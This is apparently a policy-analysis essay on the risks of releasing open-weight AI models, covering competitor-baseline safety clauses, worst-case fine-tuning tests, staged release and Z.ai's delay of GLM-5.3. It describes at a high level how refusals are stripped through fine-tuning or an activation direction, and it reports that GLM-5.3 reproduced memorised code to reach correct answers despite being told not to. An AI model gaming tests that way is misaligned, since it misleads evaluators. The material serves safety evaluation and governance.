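Some companies have written this reasoning into their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the thirteen safety frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. At least six of the thirteen referred, openly or by implication, to what rivals had released:

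- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones.
- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.
- Google DeepMind could relax the security around a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security were about as capable.
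- Meta applied its thresholds only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- Microsoft considered how much a model added to available tools, and named open-weight models among them.
- Amazon looked for help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may include other companies' models.

An open release can affect people who never download the model. When one company publishes a dangerous model with weak safeguards, other companies have a reason to relax the safeguards on their own services. Most of these companies are better known for closed models, and their services may have hundreds of millions of users.

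Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is often a sensible measure, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline, which they consider unusual in other industries. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that another airline had killed more passengers.

A company that wants to rely on such a clause has to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not noticeably raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and judging another company's model is harder. Companies also keep some of their safeguards secret. Both problems are smaller when the rival has published its weights, because anyone can then test the model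 thoroughly and can assume that a determined user will remove its refusals.

Showing that the total risk would stay the same is hard whether or not the rival's model is open. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

- **Awareness.** Attackers must know that the rival's model would help them. Many will use whichever model is famous, even if a more permissive one exists.
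- **Low switching costs.** They must be able to change models easily. Moving from a website to open weights can take hardware and skill.
- **No complementarities.** Using two models together must give attackers no advantage over using one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a model. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms a second set of users. The risk of losing control also grows with each model. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, so the second roughly doubles the total risk. The start-up's argument about Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore works only for deliberate misuse by people who would have used Kimi instead.

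### An illustration: twelve releases that each add 5%

A company may reasonably accept a small increase in risk, but small increases compound when each new open model is compared with the models already available. If the industry treats a 5% increase as acceptable and twelve models in a row each add that much, total risk rises by about 80% (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80) without any developer breaking the rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

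If the industry had used a fixed baseline, it would have compared the risk after each release with the risk before the first one. With a limit of 20% on the total increase, it would have stopped at the fourth model, when the increase reached 22%.

Now suppose that testers misjudge the sixth model, and it adds 30% instead of 5%. If the model is closed, its developer can withdraw it once someone notices the mistake, and the total falls back to 1.28 times the starting level. If its weights are public, the total stays at 1.66. Every later developer then compares its own model with that higher level, so each 5% increase adds more risk in absolute terms. After twelve releases, the total is 2.22 times the starting level.

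An open release can permanently raise the baseline that companies use to judge the added risk of new models. A closed model drops out of that baseline when its developer shuts it down or adds better safeguards, as Fable 5 did in June, but a published model stays in even if its developer regrets releasing it. Six months later, other companies can still cite it as a reason to publish something slightly stronger.

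The ratchet applies to what attackers can get, not necessarily to the harm they do. As software companies fix the flaws that a 2026 model can exploit, that model becomes less dangerous, and total risk could fall even as more models appear. Nobody can measure risk to within 5%, so the sums illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions, but they give some reason to think that an error in measurement matters more when it is permanent.

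### The companies' reply

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their clauses in similar ways. If a dangerous model is already available with weak safeguards, a company can do little to reduce the total risk by keeping its own safeguards strong. Google DeepMind writes that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The frameworks don't mention competition, but safeguards cost money and annoy customers. A company that uses them alone may lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer.

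OpenAI also attached conditions meant to prevent a race to the bottom. To lower its safeguards, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. A company that has to announce and explain such a change will probably lower its safeguards less often.

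But OpenAI's last condition only requires it to be more careful than the least careful developer, however careless that developer is. If that developer has published its model's weights, users can remove the refusals altogether, so almost any safeguard OpenAI keeps would be more protective.

The reply is also much stronger for a closed service than for an open release. If OpenAI relaxed a filter because GLM-5.3 was available, then found that criminals preferred its own model because it was easier to use, it could restore the filter that day. A developer that had published weights for the same reason could not withdraw them after making the same discovery. So even where such a clause is a tolerable reason to loosen a service's filters, a company needs much better evidence to use it as a reason to publish weights.

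A university adds practically no risk by publishing a small language model that is worse at everything dangerous than a dozen models already available for download and no cheaper to run. Requiring the university to prove this would waste its time. A company whose model slightly exceeds Kimi K3.1 Pro in several dangerous subjects and runs on cheaper hardware is in a different position, even though it could also say that similar models are already available.

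A developer may still be responsible for harm even if its release added no risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the operators liable because otherwise nobody would be.

Meta moved some way towards this view when it dropped its "uniquely enable" test. Under that test, any company could claim that its model did not uniquely enable harm as soon as a rival published something similar. Read literally, the new wording means a model can reach Meta's upper risk levels even if an attacker could have got the same help from Kimi.

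## How can a developer test a model it will not be able to recall?

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on long-answer questions about creating a biological threat, from the first idea to releasing it. The model scored 0 because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy beat the human experts, who score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes both results.

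Testing a model with its refusals intact is useful if the model is closed, since users would have to get past the refusals and the company could ban them for trying. For an open-weight model, the result applies only to people who use the model unmodified. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs worst-case fine-tuning, a test in which it trains its own model further to see how dangerous others could make it.

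Tse and colleagues explain that testers who only send requests to the released model get a lower bound on how badly it can behave. Testers get closer to the true worst case by altering the weights. Attackers can do this by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights directly, cutting parts out, or merging it with another model.

Better tools and training methods may also appear after the developer has released the weights. The developer can repeat its tests, but it can no longer withhold the weights in response to the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers accept that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

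### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, given that the original training run would have cost about $6 million.

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI's safety framework also covers a model's ability to speed up AI research, but they didn't test this because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and they doubted that a little more training would get it there.

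For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked, because the company had found earlier that browsing substantially improves results on biology tests. The training material included public question sets such as WMDP, internal datasets, and a collection of laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. OpenAI built the protocol collection because gpt-oss trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes.

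They used o3 as the main baseline. OpenAI had judged it to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it. The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

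| Biology test | What it asks for | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
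| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols.

The hacking experiment achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints.

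Wallace and colleagues attribute the model's failures more to general weaknesses than to a lack of hacking knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. A better program around the model might correct some of these weaknesses, so the finding is less reassuring than it sounds. They acknowledge that their setup was simple, and cite studies in which programs that track progress and delegate work to several agents improved performance.

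They also estimated how far an attacker could get by trying repeatedly, using this formula for the share of challenges solved within *k* attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. When *α* is lower, a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way. The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

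The same formula can estimate how later improvements might help an attacker. Suppose *p* is 10% and *α* is 0.5. An attacker would need about 173 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. If a new tool raised *p* to 20%, the attacker would need only about 39. These values are invented, but they illustrate how a modest improvement after release could make an impractical attack practical.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what attackers could do. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. In the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues (2026) call the net new harm "limited".

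OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so its study probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more novel than it was. But OpenAI also used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and it did not try restoring the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who did better on any of these could make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did. The comparison with other open models is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

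### The lighter test of Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026. Its own tests covered dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations also had early access, as Thinking Machines explained two weeks later:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules.
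- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable people, for instance in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to get help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The company said the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

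Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and reran the tests in dangerous fields. These versions also performed about as well as existing open models, and the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

That is a plausible conclusion, because stronger open models were already available. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2. But the fine-tuning study, as the company describes it, only removed the model's refusals and did not try to make it better at biology or hacking. OpenAI's experiment included both steps, and both raised the biology scores.

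Outsiders also have little to check the result with. The safety scores in the model card measure how well Inkling refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. On the adversarial part of one of these tests, FORTRESS, it scored 78%, the highest of the six open models listed. But Thinking Machines warns that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open model, and it published no scores from the more relevant tests in dangerous fields. The programmer Simon Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

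Even so, both companies did more than most. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that developers mostly rely on tests designed for closed models, which overlook the particular risks of open weights, and proposes evaluation practices in proportion to those risks. Only one family met all four of the practices labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Inkling came out too late to be included.

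### Deciding whom to imagine

OpenAI's attacker would spend millions of dollars on training, while Thinking Machines' attacker only wanted the refusals gone. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers should describe the attacker explicitly before they begin testing. The proposed profile has six attributes:

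1. technical sophistication
2. prior knowledge of the subject, such as virology
3. organizational capacity
4. operational infrastructure
5. financial capacity
6. time horizon

Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plans before a trial, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis once the results are in. A developer that specified the attacker's skill and budget before testing could not later dismiss a worrying result by claiming that the attacker was too skilled or had too much money to count.

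Wallace and colleagues specified the attacker's skills, infrastructure and budget, but not the time horizon, which may be the most important of the six for a model that nobody can recall. An attacker with two years instead of a month can also use any methods other people invent in that time.

Testing for one attacker profile may not be enough either, because the person who modifies a model may not be the one who misuses it. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns novices, who could not carry out the training OpenAI simulated but could download the modified model. The developer therefore has to ask both what a professional team could make of the weights and what a novice could do with the team's model.

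Automated tests are much better suited to the first question. For the second, developers can run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Zhang lists uplift trials as one of the three main evaluation methods, along with automated tests and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model do harm. Wallace and colleagues relied on automated tests, most of them harmless substitutes for the dangerous task.

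### A framework from a company that publishes weights

The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI gives developers a way to turn such tests into a release decision. Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people will use the model, including what oversight they will be under. With open weights, this could be anything from a hospital to an unregulated personal project.
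- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to the developer's own. Publishing weights reaches all of them at once.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do towards a particular harm. For open weights, Tse and colleagues measure what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning, not what the model does as released.
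- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because companies fix software flaws quickly or DNA suppliers screen their orders.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The threshold is therefore lower for open weights than for a closed service, which can absorb part of the risk itself. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could also become acceptable next year if defences improve.

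Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish in full |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protections from the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

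A developer cannot meet the condition for green by testing only the released version of its model, because the condition covers versions that other people might make.

For a model that moves into the red zone after release, Tse and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms check customers' identities and monitor use. The developer could examine publicly hosted derivatives, look at how people abuse similar closed services, and share warnings. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this indirect monitoring will not show the developer everything people do with the model. They set no deadline for a response and no minimum action the developer must take, so the consequences of a red rating, which are definite before release, become very uncertain afterwards.

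The framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions, so developers have to make an overall judgement. Tse and colleagues accept that two honest developers could place the same model in different zones. They also recommend lighter testing for models well below the best closed ones. Because the best closed models keep improving, a model could qualify for lighter testing and still be more dangerous than any earlier open model. The red lines are meant to catch such a model, but they can do so only if the lighter tests are good enough to show that it has crossed one.

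Z.ai was writing rules for its own kind of product. Three of the framework's eight named contributors work there, and the framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, citing Z.ai's announcement. It doesn't record which zone GLM-5.3 was in. But Z.ai endorsed stricter thresholds for open models than for its competitors' closed ones, which was hardly in its commercial interest. People who publish open models also know the practical difficulties. The framework would be a more convincing check on Z.ai if someone else applied it to Z.ai's next model.

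### How much error should a developer allow for?

None of these sources gives a number for the margin of safety, the distance a developer should keep between its model's test score and the danger threshold. A simple calculation shows what the margin depends on:

margin = *z* × *s* + *r* × *t*

The first part covers errors in the test, where *s* is the typical size of an error and *z* rises as the developer demands more certainty. The second part covers later improvements, where *r* is the number of points that better tools add each month and *t* is the number of months before the developer can act again.

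Suppose the danger threshold is 60 points, errors are typically 4 points, and new tools raise a model's score by half a point a month. A closed developer that repeats its tests every three months and accepts a 5% chance of being wrong needs a margin of 1.64 × 4 + 0.5 × 3, or about 8 points, so it can offer a model that scores 52.

An open-weight developer has to plan for the whole period in which its model remains useful to attackers, perhaps 24 months. A mistake would also last much longer, so the developer might want to be wrong only one twenty-fourth as often, which raises *z* to about 2.87. Its margin is then 2.87 × 4 + 0.5 × 24, or about 23 points, so it should not publish a model that scores above 37. A model that scored 45 would be suitable for a closed service but not for download.

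The numbers are made up, and the calculation leaves out defenders. If defenders' progress raised the danger threshold by half a point a month, it would cancel the improvement in attackers' tools, and the open developer would need a margin of only about 11 points. The margin therefore depends heavily on whether defences will improve faster than attacks, which the developer has to guess before releasing the model.

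The margin between gpt-oss and OpenAI's High threshold for biology is hard to work out. The fine-tuned model was roughly level with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. But weeks before gpt-oss, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High. The threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent. Wallace and colleagues don't estimate the margin, and some of their results were uncertain by several points.

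Better tests would narrow the uncertainty but not remove it. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could offer it anyway and tighten its safeguards later.

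### Who should check the result?

Developers currently decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to publish, and Transformer reports that they have no shared standards. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning of gpt-oss and agreed that the model had not reached High capability. Outside experts also commented on the work, and OpenAI published one list of the recommendations it implemented and another of those it did not adopt. The second list is particularly useful because it shows where the company overruled advice.

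Thinking Machines went further in one respect by giving four organisations access before release, but it wrote the public summary of their findings itself. Hiring outside testers also doesn't guarantee a reliable assessment. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

A second testing team adds most when it designs its own attacks. If two teams each have a 20% chance of missing a danger and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 4%. But if both use the same question sets and fine-tuning method, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that both miss the danger could stay close to 20%.

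Tse and colleagues want auditors of open models to have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Developers of closed models can object that such access might expose their most valuable secret, but a company that plans to publish the weights within a few weeks has much less reason to refuse.

The outside team also needs enough time, and the developer must be able to delay the release in response to its findings. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only days before Moonshot was due to publish it, which left little time for a fine-tuning study like OpenAI's. Anyone can run such a study once the weights are public, but by then a bad result is useful only as a warning to defenders.

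Checking every derivative after release is unrealistic. Casper and colleagues point to the number of models and the cost of tests that involve tampering. Testing each of the 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models once would cost about $17 million if each attack cost about $100, as the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* did. Testers could start with the most downloaded derivatives and those advertised as having refusals removed.

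## Can release in stages keep the option to stop?

Some dangers only show up once many people use a model, and a developer that has already published the weights learns about them too late. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing the model in stages. A few outsiders use it first, then the public uses it on the developer's servers, and the developer publishes the weights last or not at all. It can stop at any point before publishing them.

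OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It published four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms with outside partners in the meantime. It couldn't take back a version once it was out, but it could still have decided not to release the next one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places such choices on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Outsiders can audit a more open system more easily, but its developer has less control over the risks.

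OpenAI released GPT-2 one model size at a time. On 31 July 2026, Thinking Machines instead proposed releasing a single model in stages that differ in the kind of access people get. The table lists those stages along with the private testing that comes before them.

| Stage | What the developer learns | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Whether the model crosses known danger thresholds, including after worst-case fine-tuning | Everything, since it can cancel the release |
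| Vetted partners | What specialists can do with the model, and which weaknesses in other people's software need fixing | The partners' access, though they keep what they have learned |
| Monitored public service | How ordinary customers use and abuse the model | Any user's access, or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers' training changes the model's abilities and safeguards | The customised versions as well as the original |
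| Downloadable weights | What users and researchers choose to report | Its own service and download page, but no copies |

The developer gives up a little control at each of the early stages and most of the rest at the last one.

### Keeping the weights in during the early stages

Thinking Machines would give some vetted safety researchers "white-box" access, which lets them study what happens inside the model. One valuable result of such work was the discovery that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals. Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed open weights to discover this.

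But a developer that sends the files to researchers may lose control of them early, as Meta did with its first LLaMA. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI planned to host its image model Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Solaiman considers restricted downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their circles, but still thinks they are a barrier. A developer that is serious about being able to stop would let researchers do this work on its own machines.

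Offering a model through a public online service can expose problems quickly. When Meta released its Galactica language model in 2022 with an online demonstration, users pointed out risks such as disinformation, and Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days. A few weeks without reported problems are weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the developer sees only people who are willing to use a monitored service, and a criminal who knows that the weights will be released soon has a good reason to wait.

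### Hosted fine-tuning as a substitute for weights

Many people who want open weights mainly want to adapt a model to their own work. Hosted fine-tuning lets them do this without having the weights. The customer supplies the data and designs the training, including the formula that scores the model's errors, and the provider runs it on its own computers. Thinking Machines, which runs a service of this kind called Tinker, says the approach captures most of the benefits of openness. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is reasonable for a law firm that wants a model trained on its contracts.

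The approach also solves much of the problem with derivatives. If a provider discovers a danger in the original model, it can switch off every customised version it hosts, provided it has not let customers download them.

Customers can still train a hosted model to do harm, so this stage carries more risk than a service that only answers requests. Thinking Machines accepts this but argues that the risk is lower than with published weights, because the provider keeps the controls of a closed service. Checking the training data for dangerous material probably wouldn't be enough, because Jin and colleagues found that training on ordinary text could restore hazardous knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. A provider would also have to test the trained models.

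Hosted fine-tuning is much less useful to a hospital that cannot send its records to another company, or to a business that wants to be sure its model will still work in five years.

### The missing rules for stopping

Releasing a model in stages keeps the option to stop only if the developer is prepared to stay at one of the stages. Thinking Machines wrote that access should widen only when the evidence supports it, and that the process need not end with releasing the weights. It had not yet decided what evidence would justify the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promised a more detailed framework that would include conditions for stopping.

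Thinking Machines' next post on the subject, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026), offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on the safety of open-weight models. One suggested project was to test whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones. That would be useful to know, but it isn't a rule for when to stop a release, and the promised framework does not seem to have appeared by early December. Until it does, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company widened access because the evidence was good or because it wanted to proceed with the release.

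### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai used a short version of staged release in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model became better at exploiting them than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks and Fable 5 completed 247, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* download page.

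*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also tried the model on real software with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security teams including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they verified 2,436 flaws in 269 projects.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety and strengthened its protections. "Selected security partners will first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings," the company wrote, as quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). That article describes a limited release to trusted partners, whereas DeepLearning.AI lists ordinary subscriptions and a paid API. Both accounts may be right, because eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*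 (2026) reports that Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Z.ai may therefore have run the partner and public stages at the same time.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI co-wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not neutral, but the delay seems to have been a real change of practice.

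*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August. According to Axios, it had acknowledged on X that it could not then control how people modified or used the model. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open models, released its own versions the same day. The smallest was 217 gigabytes, and a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could load a version more than twice that size, according to *GLM-5.3* by the German technology site KIberblick.

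The licence leaves Z.ai some influence over the biggest hosts. A company that sells access to AI models, and whose group has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Smaller hosts and private users do not need a review.

### What the evaluation changed

Z.ai's download page lists many benchmark scores but no safety evaluation results, findings from the partners, or description of how the model differed after the two weeks. KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved, and found it more significant that a company known for publishing quickly had delayed at all.

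Tests of the published model suggest that its protections were still so weak that an attacker would hardly have needed a version with the refusals removed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the official release 13 attack scenarios, each with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues, who work for the competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

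The model was also closer to the best closed models at building attacks than Z.ai's own benchmarks had indicated. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular found a larger gap, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

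The delay may still have been useful, because the model might have been even easier to misuse on 14 August. Z.ai could settle the question by publishing the model's refusal rates from before and after the delay.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose publishing a model is worth 100 units to society but has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of serious harm. If the developer publishes immediately, the expected value is 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units.

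Now suppose the developer delays publication to run more tests. The delay itself reduces the expected value by 4, and the tests catch 60% of harmful models without flagging any harmless ones. The developer would hold back the model in 3% of cases and publish it in the other 97%, including the 2% in which the model is harmful but the tests miss it. The expected value is 0.97 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 4 = 73, so delaying raises it by 23.

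The result depends mostly on how much the tests catch. Holding back a harmful model avoids a cost of 1,000 but also gives up the benefit of 100, so it saves 900. If *c* is the share of harmful models that the tests catch, then:

gain from waiting = 0.05 × *c* × 900 − 4 = 45*c* − 4

The gain disappears when *c* falls to about 9%. If the tests catch only 5% of harmful models, the expected value is about 48, slightly worse than publishing immediately.

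Detecting a danger also has no value unless the developer acts on it. If the tests caught 60% of harmful models but the developer published six out of seven of those anyway, it would stop fewer than 9% of harmful models, too few to justify the delay. False alarms reduce the gain too. Abandoning one harmless model in ten would lower the value from 73 to 63.5.

A hosted service makes the delay less of a burden, because customers can use the model while they wait for the weights. This is the main advantage of releasing in stages over postponing the whole release.

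### Whether two weeks is long enough

Staged releases have no standard length. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The independent assessments of GLM-5.3 all came out after the weights did. The US government's CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, Anthropic followed on 29 September, and press reports of Irregular's findings appeared a month later. These dates are between five and eleven weeks after Z.ai announced the model. Some of these testers might have finished sooner if Z.ai had given them the weights in advance.

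Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answers, even though Irregular had told it not to. Hurried testers could easily miss this fault, because a test that marked only the answers would have given the model full credit.

But a longer delay is not always better. In the table, each week of delay loses 2 units, and the share of harmful models caught rises by less each week. The other figures are the same as before.

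| Delay | Cost of waiting | Harmful models caught | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 2 weeks | 4 | 30% | 59.5 |
| 5 weeks | 10 | 60% | 67 |
| 11 weeks | 22 | 80% | 64 |

With these made-up detection rates, a five-week delay is the best choice, but even two weeks is clearly better than no delay. To do this calculation properly, a developer would need a record of the problems found during past delays, which is another reason to publish evaluation results.

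### Announced dates and impatient rivals

Z.ai promised to release the weights in two weeks, before it had finished evaluating the model. If the partners had found something serious just before the release, the company would have had to disappoint customers who were expecting a download, and it was poorly placed to do so. Its shares fell by nearly 4% on the day of the announcement, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable", eWeek reported. The promise gave Z.ai a reason to ignore a bad result, though there is no evidence that it did.

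A release date does let defenders know how long they have, and it reassures customers that the model is delayed rather than cancelled. Z.ai could have kept most of these benefits by announcing the earliest possible date and which test results would delay the release further. Sam Altman set no new date when he postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, which made it easier to wait for the tests.

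A rival might also publish an equally capable model during the delay. The developer that waited would then lose its lead, and attackers would get a model that capable anyway. Z.ai could have waited eleven weeks and still published before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that expects a rival to overtake it within days has less to gain by waiting.

### The head start for defenders

A delay can be worthwhile even if the tests find nothing, because defenders can use the model before attackers have the weights. In the example above, immediate release has an expected harm of 50. If a delay has a downside of 4 and the tests catch no harmful models, it breaks even when the defenders' head start reduces the expected harm by 8%.

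Two weeks probably did not give defenders enough time in this case. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, its public ledger listed 53 of the 2,436 flaws as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Software maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to deal with the embargoed flaws before the weights came out. They may already have fixed some in private, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 would not necessarily find the same flaws. But users also have to install each fix before it protects them.

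Thinking Machines recognises that defenders prepare by working with capable models, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It suggests vetting defenders and monitoring use, and says the stages have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

Defenders can sometimes benefit from a model without having its weights. By 18 August, ten days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, engineers at the American web-hosting company Vercel had tried the model as a tool for finding bugs in websites. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expected its low cost to make it "a boon for defensive security work". Z.ai could still have decided then not to publish the weights.

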